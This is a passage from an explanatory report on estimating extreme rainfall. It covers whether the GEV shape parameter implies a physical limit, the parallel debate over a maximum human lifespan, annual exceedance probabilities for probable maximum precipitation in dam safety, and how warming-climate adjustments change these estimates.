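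Papalexiou and Koutsoyiannis cut the 5,049 records of at least 80 years into pieces of 10 to 115 years and fitted curves to show how the average and standard deviation of ξ changed with length. For infinitely long records, the curves approach an average of 0.114 and a standard deviation of 0.045. If the true values follow a normal distribution with that average and standard deviation, only about half a percent of stations have a negative ξ. As a check, the researchers simulated 15,137 records of the same lengths as the real ones, with ξ drawn from that distribution. The estimates from the simulated records averaged 0.104, with a standard deviation of 0.11, close to the 0.092 and 0.12 from the real records.

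They concluded that a bounded distribution is "completely inappropriate for rainfall". They advised engineers whose data give a negative ξ to use zero instead, or 0.114 for extra safety. In the worked example, replacing an estimate of −0.1 with zero raises the 10,000-year depth from 281 mm to 376 mm, and replacing it with 0.114 raises the depth to 589 mm.

Their world map of corrected estimates is weaker evidence than it looks. The formula they use to correct for short records pulls every estimate strongly towards 0.114. For example, it turns an estimate of −0.2 from a 45-year record into about +0.01. Before the correction, 52 of the map's 534 cells had a negative average. None did afterwards, but that mostly reflects the assumption behind the formula. The table of record lengths is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the correction.

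Serinaldi and Kilsby (2014), in *Rainfall extremes*, checked these findings using every daily rainfall above a high threshold instead of one value a year. They fitted the generalized Pareto distribution, which is the counterpart of the GEV for such data and has the same ξ. They analysed each season separately, using 1,898 series covering 1970 to 2011 and 113 series covering 1900 to 2011. As the records grew longer, the average ξ again rose to a positive value, which ranged from 0.06 in winter to 0.10 in spring.

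Their results are more compatible with upper limits, though. Many stations still had a negative ξ after correction, and values were particularly low in northern Europe. Taken at face value, the fitted winter distribution implies that about 20 percent of stations have a truly negative ξ, compared with half a percent in the earlier survey. Serinaldi and Kilsby consider this difference only apparent, because almost none of the negative estimates were statistically significant. Winter had the largest number of significant negative estimates, 16 of 1,898, but chance alone would produce about 47 if every true value were zero.

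This finding is good evidence against a maximum just above the existing records, but poor evidence against one far above them. With about 75 storms in each series, the standard error of ξ is about 0.11, so a station with a true value of −0.05 would rarely give an estimate that differs significantly from zero.

The National Academies cite an analysis of more than 5,000 river flood records in the United States that favoured heavy tails without a limit, as rain gauge records do. They note that the samples are small and the method rests on assumptions, but conclude that the statistical evidence does not support a bound on precipitation and points to "unbounded, heavy-tailed distributions".

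### What else can look like a heavy tail

A curve fitted to a century of rain need not keep its shape for much rarer storms.

One reason is that most places get their heaviest rain from more than one kind of storm. Suppose ordinary storms at a site can bring at most 250 mm in a day, and once in 50 years on average a hurricane brings anything from 150 to 500 mm. A 30-year record has a 55 percent chance of containing no hurricane. An engineer with such a record might correctly estimate the limit for ordinary storms but mistake it for the limit at the site, which is twice as high. If the record does contain a large hurricane, that one value can push the estimate of ξ above zero, which would imply that there is no limit, although both kinds of storm have one. Deserts present a similar problem, because some years bring a large storm and most bring almost no rain.

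Analysts could fit a separate curve to each storm type and combine the results, but they would have to classify every storm and would have even less data for each curve.

The climate also varies over decades. Serinaldi and Kilsby point out that if a distribution's parameters fluctuate, the combined data usually have a heavier tail than the distribution has at any one time. A gauge that recorded a wet half-century and a dry one could therefore show a heavy tail even if neither period had one. They think this is a more likely explanation than a threshold set too low, which would mix ordinary rain with extreme rain. In their data, however, the estimates fluctuated around zero at the highest thresholds and became clearly positive only when lower thresholds included more moderate rainfalls.

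Another mathematical difficulty is that the theory behind the GEV distribution applies to the largest of an infinite number of values, whereas a typical station in the worldwide data has about 87 rainy days a year. Papalexiou and Koutsoyiannis worked out the distribution of the largest of 87 values drawn from a realistic distribution of daily rain, whose maxima should, in theory, approach the Gumbel type, with ξ = 0. A GEV curve with ξ = 0.10 described the result better than a Gumbel curve did, and the match with the Gumbel type was still unsatisfactory for the largest of 10 million values.

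They reasonably take this as a reason to use a positive ξ in design, since the Gumbel curve would badly underestimate rare rainfalls and the GEV curve errs on the safe side. But it also means that one could expect an average ξ of about 0.1 even if the true tail of daily rain is much lighter.

### The case for a limit

The physical argument for a maximum is that the atmosphere contains a finite amount of water, winds can bring only so much more to one place in a day, and the energy that drives the air upward is also finite. An unbounded distribution must therefore be wrong for large enough rainfall amounts. Papalexiou and Koutsoyiannis call a bound on daily rain physically inconsistent, but they don't explain why, and it seems easier to defend the view that having no bound is inconsistent.

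However, it may not matter that an unbounded distribution gives impossible rainfalls some probability. In the worked example with ξ = +0.1, the chance of a kilometre of rain in one day is about 1 in 10^35 per year. The true probability is surely zero, but the difference is too small to affect the design of a spillway.

The objection matters more if the storms that engineers design for can come close to the limit. Robert Horton thought they could. In 1919 he expected large observed rainfalls to cluster near the limit as records accumulated, so that hydrologists could eventually identify it from the data. According to the National Academies, later observations have not clustered in this way. Horton also tried to calculate the limit from the speed and size of updrafts and the vapour they carry, and later from downdrafts, the sorting of raindrops by size and the rotation of storms. The work was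 unfinished when he died in 1945. Little research on the question has followed, and nobody has yet worked out the greatest possible speed of an updraft.

The observations do not pile up near a maximum, which rules out a limit close to the largest of them but not a higher one. Rainfall at a site might follow the curve for ξ = +0.1 up to 1,000 mm, the most the atmosphere can deliver there. Without that limit, a day above 1,000 mm would occur about once in a million years. The 15,137 stations of the worldwide survey have about 1.1 million station-years between them, so if all of them followed this curve without a limit, they would be expected to record only about one such day. Its absence would go unnoticed, and even the best data available would show a heavy tail with no sign of the limit.

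This is why the strongest argument for bounded models relies on information from outside the gauge record. An engineer could take a limit from physical reasoning, such as the PMP, and use the data only to fit the rest of the curve. In the example, a GEV curve with its endpoint at 700 mm gives a 10,000-year depth of 321 mm. Doubling the assumed endpoint to 1,400 mm raises this depth to only 349 mm. Even a rough idea of the limit could therefore be enough to estimate design depths closely.

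The weakness of the GEV formula is that one parameter controls both the endpoint and how the curve bends, so fixing the endpoint forces the curve to start bending well below it. If real rainfall followed the curve for ξ = +0.1 until close to 1,400 mm, the 10,000-year depth would be 554 mm, and the bounded model would underestimate it by more than a third. A model with a fourth parameter can rise steeply first and level off later, but it requires estimating one more number from the data.

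For rivers, layers of sediment can supply some of the missing evidence, because they may show that no flood has passed a certain level for thousands of years. Suppose the worked example describes yearly peak flows in cubic metres per second, and the deposits show no flow above 400 in 3,000 years. If ξ were +0.1, the chance of seeing no such flow in that time would be about 5 percent, so the deposits count against a heavy tail. If ξ were 0, the chance would be 87 percent, and if ξ were −0.1, it would be 100 percent, because 400 is then the endpoint. The deposits would greatly improve the estimate of the 10,000-year flood, but they would barely help distinguish a river with an upper limit from one without.

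The National Academies argue that engineers should design for a very rare depth even if a limit exists. If the fitted ξ is zero or positive, the distribution has no endpoint. If ξ is slightly negative, the endpoint is far above even the million-year depth, and a small change in the data or the fitting method can change it greatly. If ξ is strongly negative, the endpoint is usable but has little advantage over a rare depth. In the example with ξ = −0.2, the endpoint is 250 mm and the million-year depth is 241 mm.

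This argument seems right for design, provided somebody is willing to choose the probability. The shortage of data still makes the estimate uncertain, since the million-year depth in the example ranges from 241 to 994 mm depending on ξ.

### The same dispute about human lifespan

Researchers who study extreme old age use the same mathematics and have reached opposite conclusions. If ξ is negative, the risk of death climbs without bound as a person approaches some maximum age, whereas if ξ is zero, the risk at very high ages stays constant from year to year, so nobody is certain to die by any particular age.

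Einmahl, Einmahl and de Haan (2019), in *Limits to Human Life Span Through Extreme Value Theory*, used the exact ages of about 285,000 Dutch residents who died between 1986 and 2015 at 92 or older. They found an upper limit on life span that did not rise over the 30 years, although the number of people reaching about 95 almost tripled. An earlier analysis by the same researchers covered 75,000 deaths at 94 or older. In *The oldest human does not get any older* (2017), Tilburg University announced that it had found "a clear ceiling", and Silicon Republic gave the figures as 115.7 years for women and 114.1 for men.

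Jeanne Calment of France, the longest-lived person on record, reached 122.45 years. A ceiling for the Dutch population doesn't strictly apply to her, but if the ceiling is biological, it is hard to see how a Frenchwoman could exceed it by almost seven years.

Rootzén and Zholud (2017), in *Human life is unlimited*, started at a higher age. They analysed 566 people from western countries and Japan who had lived to at least 110 and whose ages had passed the strictest checks. They found no sign that the risk of death changed after 110. A constant risk corresponds to ξ = 0 and no limit. They estimated the chance of surviving each further year at about 47 percent, so about 1 in 3 million people who reach 110 would reach 130.

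The starting age probably explains much of the disagreement. *Is there a cap on longevity?* (Belzile, Davison and colleagues, 2021) notes that the risk of death certainly rises until at least 105. A generalized Pareto distribution fitted mostly to deaths around 100 needs a negative ξ to reproduce that rise, and a negative ξ implies a maximum age. The Gompertz distribution, which demographers commonly use, also has a rising risk but no maximum age. Two researchers could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same deaths by choosing different formulas. The Dutch data begin at 92, so this criticism seems to apply to them.

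A similar problem affects rainfall, but including more ordinary rain makes the tail look heavier instead of making it look limited, as including more ordinary old age does for lifespan. *A general estimator for the right endpoint* (2014) applies a method for estimating such limits to 1,272 women who lived past 110. It cites a related warning by Kaufmann and Reiss that even when the best-fitting curve has a limit, extreme value theory allows for there being none.

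The way researchers collect ages can also affect whether the data show a limit. The database that Rootzén and Zholud used lists people who died within certain years, so it leaves out anyone who was still alive when that period ended. When they ignored this omission, the Japanese records appeared to show a limit of 116.0 years and the French records none. Once they corrected for it, neither country's records showed a limit. Rainfall records similarly leave out storms that surveyors never measured.

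Belzile and colleagues found that the risk of death levels off at around age 109, and most of their best estimates have no maximum age. But the lower ends of their 95 percent confidence intervals are around 130 years. The data therefore count against a limit of 116 but are compatible with one of 135, so they don't prove that human life has no limit.

*The shortness of human life constitutes its limit* (Milholland, Dong and Vijg, 2018) defends an earlier claim that lifespan is limited, but adds that the dispute makes little practical difference. The paper argues that a "merely astronomically small" chance of living far beyond 120 works as a limit just as a zero chance would. The National Academies' case for using a rare rainfall depth follows the same logic, but it depends on stating the probability. Rootzén and Zholud's figures imply that about 1 in 70,000 people who reach 110 would reach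 125. They expect between about 3,000 and 19,000 people over 110 to die in the countries they studied between 2018 and 2042, depending on how fast that age group grows. The chance that at least one of them reaches 125 is then between 4 and 23 percent, which is too high to call astronomically small.

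## Giving the maximum a probability

Designing for a very rare rainfall depth instead of a maximum requires an estimate of how rare that depth is. Dam agencies had a more immediate need for such estimates because they can't afford to repair all their dams at once. The probable maximum precipitation (PMP) and the probable maximum flood (PMF) show whether a dam meets the standard, but not how urgently it needs work.

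Suppose Dam A can pass 90 percent of its PMF and Dam B only 60 percent. An agency that ranks them by how far they fall short of the PMF repairs Dam B first. But suppose the flood that would destroy Dam A has an annual chance of 1 in 20,000 and would kill 200 people, while the flood that would destroy Dam B has an annual chance of 1 in 1,000 and would kill two. The expected death toll is then 0.01 a year for Dam A and 0.002 for Dam B, so repairing Dam A would save five times as many lives on average.

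Agencies call this approach risk-informed decision making. According to the National Academies, those that have moved to it over the past two decades include the Army Corps of Engineers, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, the Tennessee Valley Authority and the Bureau of Reclamation, which runs federal dams in the West. The critical input to this approach is a flood hazard curve, and the PMF supplies at most one point on it.

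### The objection to zero risk

According to the review *PMP and Climate Variability and Change*, the early term "maximum possible precipitation" implied that a dam built to it had no risk of failing in a flood. The review says engineers should understand PMP as a quantity with a very small chance of being exceeded, but the formal definition still described a physical maximum.

The National Academies list Alexander (1965), Yevjevich (1968) and Klemeš (1993) among the critics of this definition and the methods behind it. The critics objected that PMP does not achieve "no risk" and that its estimates neglect uncertainty. Alexander also pointed to the alternative of dropping the upper bound and estimating an annual exceedance probability (AEP).

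If a storm can exceed the published PMP, there is some probability that one will, whether or not anybody calculates it. A defender could reply that a chance of 1 in 10 million a year is as good as zero. That is reasonable for a single dam, but less so for a whole country's dams. If each of 16,000 high-hazard dams has an annual chance of 1 in 100,000 of receiving more than its PMP, the expected number of exceedances is

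16,000 × 0.00001 = 0.16 a year

or about one every six years. At 1 in 10 million, it would be one every 625 years. One great storm could exceed the PMP at several neighbouring dams, so the exceedances would tend to come in clusters with longer gaps between them. Some dams would also survive, because they have spare height or because the ground was dry.

Australia accepted this reasoning early. Its national flood guidance has included AEP estimates for PMP since 1987.

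### Extending the rainfall curve

The most direct way to estimate the AEP of PMP is to extend a rainfall frequency curve until it reaches the PMP. The National Academies credit Schaefer (1994) with introducing methods for this. NOAA's curves stop at an AEP of 1 in 1,000, so analysts have to build longer ones. Since the late 1990s they have done so for some of the largest American dams, including Friant and Shasta in California, usually for AEPs between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million.

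Analysts first group rain gauges whose records vary in similar ways. They usually divide each gauge's yearly maxima by a typical value for that gauge to make wet and dry sites comparable, then pool the results and fit one distribution to them. Multiplying this shared curve by a particular site's typical value converts it back into rainfall depths. Another adjustment converts rainfall at single points into an average over the basin. The annual exceedance probability (AEP) of the PMP is the probability at which the finished curve reaches the PMP depth.

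The answer depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Take the 100-square-kilometre basin from the earlier flood example, which has a 24-hour PMP of 530 mm. Suppose its yearly maximum rainfall follows a generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution with a location parameter of 100 mm and a scale parameter of 30 mm. The AEP of the PMP is then

| Shape parameter ξ | AEP of 530 mm |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1.7 million |
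| 0.05 | 1 in 49,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 7,300 |

A century of data from one gauge could not distinguish these three values of ξ. If an analyst considers them equally likely, the average of the three probabilities is about 1 in 19,000. Most of that average comes from the highest probability, so the average, or "expected", AEP can be much higher than the middle estimate. It is still the right figure for calculating expected deaths, provided the analyst has weighted the three values sensibly.

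The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Research to Develop Guidance on Extreme Precipitation Frequency Estimates in Orographic Regions* (2026) also shows how the stated uncertainty depends on the statistical method. It tests ways of estimating rainfall with AEPs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million in mountainous areas. Bureau of Reclamation researchers did the work, using the Tennessee River Valley as their test area. They used a clustering algorithm to sort the valley's rain gauges into 14 groups by location, elevation, average annual rainfall and average yearly maximum.

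The researchers then fitted GEV distributions to each group in two ways. One used L-moments, which summarize a record through weighted combinations of its ranked values, and estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. The other used Bayesian inference, which gives a probability distribution for every parameter of the curve. The L-moments method consistently gave narrower uncertainty ranges. The researchers think the Bayesian method accounts for uncertainty better, which suggests that the L-moments ranges are too narrow. Even the Bayesian ranges leave out uncertainty about whether the GEV distribution was the right choice, which the study did not focus on.

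The return period of PMP is harder to estimate for short storms. Gauges that record rain over periods of less than a day are so sparse that the National Academies consider frequency analyses of their data unsuitable for this purpose. Existing estimates of the AEP therefore cover storms of one to three days over large basins, and are of little help for a small dam or a nuclear plant where the main danger is a cloudburst.

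### Moving storms at random

Stochastic storm transposition, which Foufoula-Georgiou described in 1989, uses the rainfall patterns of whole storms instead of separate gauge records. A computer places recorded storms at random within a region, whereas in conventional transposition an analyst places each one where it would do the most harm. The computer calculates how much rain each storm would have dropped on the basin, and repeats this many times to estimate how often the rain would exceed any given depth.

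Imagine a region of 200,000 square kilometres with 30 years of radar records that contain one exceptional storm. It would drop more than 500 mm on a certain small basin only if its centre fell within a particular area of 300 square kilometres. If the centre is equally likely to fall anywhere in the region, the annual chance is

1/30 × 300/200,000 = 0.00005

or 1 in 20,000. Thirty years of records can thus yield an estimate for a much rarer event, because most storms miss any particular basin.

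But the estimate rests on a single storm. With a second storm like it in the records, the chance would double to 1 in 10,000, and with neither it would be zero, because moving storms around does not make them larger. The estimate also depends on the region's boundary. If the analyst doubled the region's area and found no other such storm in the added half, the chance would fall to 1 in 40,000. In the traditional method, adding territory can bring in storms that raise the PMP, but adding territory without great storms leaves it unchanged.

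Radar has revived interest in the method because it records the full pattern of a storm. But the National Academies conclude that radar records are still too short to estimate storms as large as PMP. They also note that the method's uncertainty ranges, like those for La Joie Dam, depend on expert judgement, in this case about where storms can go.

The calculation helps explain why the AEP of PMP should vary with basin size. A storm has to strike almost exactly the right place to bring extreme rain to a basin of 100 square kilometres, but one large enough to do so over 10,000 square kilometres can be many kilometres off centre and still soak most of the basin. Other things being equal, storms should therefore reach the PMP more often over large basins. Australian guidance links the AEP of PMP to basin area.

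### The estimates so far

According to the National Academies, the range of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 million for the AEP of PMP comes from western American basins of hundreds to several thousand square miles and applies to atmospheric rivers and other large winter-type storms. Schaefer noted that the underlying studies were meant to produce rainfall curves for extreme storms, not specifically to estimate the AEP of PMP. The National Academies found no comprehensive study of the methods for estimating it.

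Their main example is Whittier Narrows Dam in California, whose basin covers 555 square miles. The Army Corps of Engineers' mean estimate of the AEP of PMP there is about 4.7 × 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 21,000. The highest plausible probability is almost a thousand times the lowest. The National Academies think it is important to state the range, though they say analysts typically use a single figure.

At Whittier Narrows, a storm larger than PMP might be expected within a few thousand years or within a few million. An engineer who reports only that the dam meets the PMP standard, or only the mean, hides this uncertainty. Reporting only the mean may also suggest that someone has measured the probability.

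### From a rainfall curve to a flood curve

A flood can have a different annual exceedance probability from the rain that caused it, because the same storm produces a larger flood on frozen ground than on dry soil. To produce a hazard curve, the engineer considers the whole range of conditions and weights each by how often it occurs, whereas the probable maximum flood is calculated from one severe set.

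In the earlier flood example, the lake behind the dam had to rise 4 metres to reach the crest. The next table gives the rain needed to raise it that far under three ground conditions. It uses the same distribution of rain as before, with ξ = 0.05. It also assumes that the ground is frozen in 10 percent of great storms, absorbs 4 mm an hour in 30 percent, and absorbs 10 mm an hour in the remaining 60 percent.

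| Ground | Share of storms | Rain needed (mm) | AEP of that rain | Contribution to annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 10% | 486 | 1 in 20,000 | 4.9 in a million |
| Absorbs 4 mm an hour | 30% | 550 | 1 in 73,000 | 4.1 in a million |
| Absorbs 10 mm an hour | 60% | 644 | 1 in 400,000 | 1.5 in a million |

Adding the contributions gives an annual chance of 10.5 in a million, or about 1 in 95,000, that the lake reaches the crest. Assuming frozen ground in every storm would give a chance of 1 in 20,000, and assuming absorbent soil in every storm would give 1 in 400,000. Frozen ground accounts for nearly half of the risk, although it is present in only a tenth of storms.

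The calculation treats ground conditions and rainfall as independent. If the greatest storms come only in summer, frozen ground adds nothing to the risk from them, and the engineer needs a separate rainfall curve for each season.

A full study also varies the starting level of the lake, the position of the storm and the order in which heavier and lighter rain falls. There are too many combinations to list in a table, so a computer draws each condition at random, runs the storm through the basin model and records the highest lake level. For this dam, it would need to simulate about 10 million years to produce 100 cases of overtopping. Engineers can reduce the work by simulating mostly extreme storms and correcting for having chosen them more often than they occur.

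This method gives a probability for every lake level, including the level reached in the PMF. The Bureau of Reclamation nevertheless advises its analysts not to assign an AEP to the PMF. One difficulty is that many combinations of rain and soil can produce the same flood.

### How rare is rare enough

A hazard curve doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable. For that, agencies use guidelines that relate the probability of failure to the number of people it would kill. Suppose a guideline allows each dam an average of 0.001 deaths a year. Then

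allowed annual chance of failure = 0.001 / number of deaths

The allowed chance of a failure is 1 in 10,000 if it would kill ten people, 1 in 100,000 if it would kill 100, and 1 in a million if it would kill 1,000. Because the consequences of failure differ between dams, no single flood probability would meet federal guidelines at every dam. The National Academies illustrate this with four hypothetical dams, two of which exceed the tolerable risk.

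This makes a uniform PMP standard look arbitrary. If a dam fails whenever rainfall exceeds its PMP, and the AEP is the mean estimate for Whittier Narrows, the dam meets the 0.001 guideline only if its failure would kill no more than 21 people. If the AEP is 1 in 10 million, the limit is 10,000. For a real dam both limits would be lower, because earthquakes, leaks and weak embankments can also cause failure and this calculation counts only extreme rain.

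Average deaths per year don't capture everything that matters to the public, though. A 1 in 10,000 annual chance of ten deaths and a 1 in 10 million annual chance of 10,000 deaths both average 0.001 deaths a year, but many people would find the second worse. Choosing a guideline is partly a political decision, which regulators avoid making openly when they require the PMP.

### The case for a fixed standard

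Under the existing standard, very few dams have failed in floods that exceeded their design criteria. This is some evidence that PMP is very rare, but it gives little indication of how rare. If 16,000 dams had met the standard for 50 years, one would expect about 80 exceedances at an AEP of 1 in 10,000, eight at 1 in 100,000, and fewer than one at 1 in a million. The small number of failures is therefore evidence against 1 in 10,000, but it barely helps distinguish between the other two, particularly since not every exceedance destroys a dam.

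A fixed standard is also easier to enforce. A state inspector can compare a spillway's capacity with a published flood, whereas checking a hazard curve means reviewing the choice of gauges, the fitted distribution and the simulated soil conditions. An owner who doesn't want to pay for a larger spillway could hire a consultant to find a more favourable curve. But owners can also commission new PMP studies, and experts' estimates of the PMF for Edenville Dam differ by more than a factor of two.

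The most serious technical objection is that the probabilities are extrapolated far beyond the data. The National Academies acknowledge that uncertainty ranges for depths as rare as PMP are often too wide to be useful for decisions. In 1994 an earlier committee found serious flaws in PMP but advised against immediate widespread changes, partly for "lack of a clearly better alternative". Thirty years later, the statistical methods are better, but estimates of the million-year storm still rely on about a century of measurements.

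This objection is a strong one against quoting a precise AEP for PMP, but a weaker one against using hazard curves to rank repairs. The dams that most need attention tend to be those that would fail in much smaller floods. Edenville had an annual chance of overtopping greater than 1 in 200, which engineers could have estimated without any knowledge of the million-year storm. Agencies can rank such dams reasonably well even if the far end of the curve is uncertain. The uncertainty matters much more when they decide whether a dam that already passes most of the PMF needs further work.

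### The 2024 definition

In 2024 the National Academies proposed defining PMP as the depth of precipitation, for a particular duration, location and area, with an "extremely low annual probability of being exceeded, for a specified climate period". This definition contains no physical limit, and an estimate can change with the climate. It also replaces the old dual definition by describing only the quantity to be estimated, not the procedure for estimating it.

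The definition doesn't specify the probability. The National Academies want NOAA and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to develop guidance on choosing it with other federal agencies, the states and the Association of State Dam Safety Officials. The chosen annual exceedance probability (AEP) could vary with location, duration and area. In the long run, analysts would estimate the corresponding precipitation depth from large sets of computer-simulated storms.

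Much of the practical effect depends on which AEP agencies choose. In the worked example with ξ = 0.05, the depth is 451 mm at an AEP of 1 in 10,000, 567 mm at 1 in 100,000 and 843 mm at 1 in 10 million. The traditional PMP of 530 mm is near the lower end of this range. Agencies could choose an AEP close to that of existing estimates, which would spare many owners expensive changes, but the old procedure would still largely determine how safe dams are. Basing the AEP on how many deaths are acceptable would avoid this, but some dams could then need much larger spillways and others smaller ones.

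The National Academies asked NOAA, dam and nuclear regulators, and the professional bodies for meteorologists, civil engineers and state dam officials to adopt the definition. In *Probable Maximums Should Probably Have Rare Probabilities*, a paper for the state dam officials' annual conference, Kinder and Margo (2025) predict that the change from a limit to a probability will by itself have significant implications for dam safety programmes. They also expect it to be difficult to extrapolate credibly to such rare events while stating the uncertainty for different climate periods.

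NOAA has been slow to settle the matter. *Modernizing PMP DRAFT Partnership Engagement Strategy* (2025) treats the new definition and the guidance on AEPs as foundations for the rest of the work. NOAA plans to develop the definition with users during the project's first three years. In December 2025, the project's public web page, *Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation Modernization*, still defined PMP as the greatest depth "meteorologically possible".

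Mahoney (2026), who leads the project, reports in *Project Updates* that the working group meant to help develop the definition was still at the draft stage in October 2026. The support team that had contributed the group's framework left at the end of the 2026 fiscal year. The law that ordered the modernization gives NOAA six years from the National Academies' report to issue new estimates, and NOAA expects to issue the first by June 2030 if the project is fully funded.

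## Estimating the maximum in a warming climate and with weather models

The 2024 definition of probable maximum precipitation (PMP) refers to a climate period because warm air can hold more water vapour than cold air, about 7 percent more per degree Celsius. This rate follows from the Clausius–Clapeyron equation, which relates the pressure of saturated vapour to temperature. If rainfall has a physical maximum, that maximum should rise as the climate warms, unless storms also change in a way that offsets the extra moisture.

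The traditional method can account for warming, because it makes a storm's maximized rainfall proportional to the greatest precipitable water at the site. But American analysts have estimated this maximum as though moisture had no trend. According to the National Academies, extreme dew points and precipitable water have risen across the United States, so the historical figures tend to underestimate the moisture now available to storms. The Academies recommend new moisture maps for the present climate. Even with new maps, the usual limit of 1.5 on the maximization factor could leave out part of the increase, because the maximized rainfall of a storm already at the limit does not rise with the maximum dew point.

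### Adjusting an estimate for warming

To estimate the PMP in a future climate, the National Academies give this formula:

PMP_future = PMP_present × (1 + α)^ΔT

Here ΔT is the warming in degrees and α is the growth in extreme rain per degree. For a PMP of 600 mm, 2 °C of warming and an α of 7 percent, the result is

600 × 1.07² = 687 mm

which is an increase of 14.5 percent.

The rate and the temperature change must refer to the same area. Suppose extreme rain grows by 7 percent per degree of global warming, and a region warms by 3 °C while the world warms by 2 °C. An engineer who used the regional warming to adjust a 600 mm estimate would get 735 mm, 48 mm too much.

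Even a small increase in PMP can matter to a dam. In the earlier flood example, the 24-hour PMP was 530 mm, and 550 mm of rain raised the lake to the crest of the dam. If PMP increases by 7 percent per degree of warming, a little over half a degree would bring it to 550 mm.

Warming also makes a given rainfall depth more likely. With the rainfall distribution used earlier and a shape parameter of 0.05, 530 mm had an annual exceedance probability (AEP) of 1 in 49,000. If 2 °C of warming increased every storm's rain by 14.5 percent, 530 mm would become as likely as 463 mm was before, with an AEP of about 1 in 13,000. A dam that still met the old PMP would face a larger rainfall nearly four times as often.

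### What the formula leaves out

The formula increases only the moisture in a storm, by 7 percent per degree of warming. Warming could also change the speed of the updraft, the share of the moisture that falls as rain, and the storm's path. The National Academies describe several such effects, which partly oppose each other.

As the climate warms, the upper air warms more than the air near the ground, which makes the atmosphere more stable and reduces the intensity of rain. But the heat released when the extra vapour condenses strengthens the storm. Over land, relative humidity near the ground falls, so thunderstorms are harder to set off. Energy can then build up for longer before one starts, and the storm can be more violent.

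The balance depends on the type of storm. Short, intense rain from thunderstorms will probably increase by more than 7 percent per degree of warming. In atmospheric rivers that cross mountains, the heaviest rain may shift downwind, so the percentage increase could be larger on the sheltered side than on the windward side. Applying a single rate to a whole state would ignore this difference.

Studies also suggest that the growth rate is higher for rarer rainfall. The National Academies therefore call 7 percent a "conservative starting point". They apparently mean it is probably too low, whereas dam engineers usually call an estimate conservative when it is safely high.

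*Observed climatological relationships of extreme daily precipitation events with precipitable water* (Kunkel, Stevens and colleagues, 2020) reports that extreme daily rainfall in the contiguous United States averaged about twice the water vapour in the column of air above. The ratio showed signs of increasing in the moistest air, where PMP storms occur, so 7 percent more moisture could bring more than 7 percent more rain. However, this pattern comes from comparing observed storms with each other, and warming may not reproduce it.

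### How much PMP could rise

*Probable maximum precipitation and climate change* (2013) used climate models and simplified storm models to project changes in moisture and upward motion under RCP8.5, a scenario with very high greenhouse gas emissions. Maximum water vapour over the continental United States was projected to increase by about 20 to 30 percent by 2071–2100, which corresponds to 2.7 to 3.9 °C of warming at 7 percent per degree. Changes in the strongest vertical and horizontal winds were too small to offset this increase, so the paper concluded that PMP will rise.

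In announcing the study, NOAA gave 20 to 30 percent as the increase in maximum precipitation, not just in vapour. Going from vapour to precipitation assumes, as moisture maximization does, that a storm's strength doesn't depend on its moisture. The result for winds is also weaker evidence about cloudbursts, because global climate models of that period were too coarse to simulate individual thunderstorms.

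*The Impact of Climate Change on Operational Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimates* (Visser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examines the highest dew points that persist for many hours in Australia, which PMP analysts there use to measure moisture. A conference abstract on the work, *On the need for non-stationarity in operational estimates of Probable Maximum Precipitation* (2022), reports that these dew points have risen over the past 60 years and should keep rising under every emissions scenario modelled. UNSW (2022), the university where the research took place, puts the resulting increase in PMP at an average of 14 to 38 percent for 546 large dams, with the 38 percent figure applying to the highest emissions through to 2100.

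These figures show how much the published estimates would rise if analysts put future dew points into the existing procedure. The largest real storms may not grow by the same amount.

The largest projected increase is for the Pacific Northwest. *Probable Maximum Precipitation in the U.S. Pacific Northwest in a Changing Climate* (Chen, Hossain and Leung, 2017) found that PMP would rise by 50 percent by 2099 under RCP8.5. Most of the increase came from greater moisture. Changes in storm efficiency added a little, while changes in the path of the moist air tended to reduce the increase.

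A 50 percent increase would require 6 °C of warming at 7 percent per degree, or 4.7 °C at about 9 percent per degree of dew point, the rate for a whole saturated column. The way analysts measure moisture could therefore explain part of the difference between this projection and the others. Chen and colleagues also found that their PMP estimates varied more than estimates of ordinary extreme rainfall, so giving 50 percent as a single figure understates the uncertainty.

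All three studies project an increase that comes mainly from the extra vapour in warmer air, so they are not fully independent evidence of the size of the increase.

### Colorado and Australia change their rules

Colorado adopted new dam safety rules in November 2019 that include an "atmospheric moisture factor" for spillway design. Bill McCormick, the state's director of dam safety, said the earlier methods for estimating rainfall were "all backward-looking" (Colorado Politics, *State evaluating dam safety in context of climate change*, 2019). Colorado Dam Safety's *Basis and Purpose for Rules and Regulations for Dam Safety* (2019) bases the factor on a 3.5 percent increase in moisture per degree Fahrenheit, or about 6.4 percent per degree Celsius. At that rate, 2 °C of warming would increase moisture by 13 percent.

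The rule uses a 50-year horizon, which the state treats as the useful life of a dam. Many dams last longer. Edenville Dam was more than 90 years old when it failed, and a dam built today could be exposed to much more warming than will occur in the next 50 years.

The adjustment is also small compared with other changes to Colorado's estimates. The regional study behind the rule replaced the old federal PMP values, and in North Park it cut the 24-hour PMP by an average of 62 percent. Adding 13 percent for warming would raise the new value there only from 38 to 43 percent of the old one, so a dam could still have to handle far less rain than before.

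Australia revised its national flood guide, *Australian Rainfall and Runoff*, in August 2024. The earlier edition recommended a uniform increase of 5 percent per degree, according to *Climate change impacts on flooding* (2025). The new rates depend on storm length and apply to rainfalls up to and including the PMP. The table applies the rates and "likely" ranges from Wasko's *Updated Guidance* to two hypothetical PMP values.

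| Duration | PMP before warming (mm) | Increase per °C of global warming | PMP after 2 °C (mm) | Likely range (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 300 | 15% (7–28%) | 397 | 343–492 |
| 24 hours | 600 | 8% (2–15%) | 700 | 624–794 |

The rates come from a review of more than 300 studies, but some of the evidence is limited. Most research on extreme rain in Australia covers the populated eastern seaboard, so the guide uses the same rates for the whole country. *Update to the Climate Change Considerations chapter in Australian Rainfall and Runoff*, from the federal climate department (DCCEEW), explains that the rates also draw on evidence from more common rainfalls. Applying them to the PMP therefore depends partly on physical reasoning about how the largest storms behave.

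Australian engineers must also allow for warming that has already happened, because the guide's rainfall data centre on 1961 to 1990. If the world has warmed by 1 °C since then, a 24-hour PMP of 600 mm should already be 648 mm, and another degree would raise it to 700 mm. The hydrologist Rory Nathan explained, in answers published by the Australian Water School, that the old PMP procedures remain current but engineers need to adjust the results for present and future temperatures.

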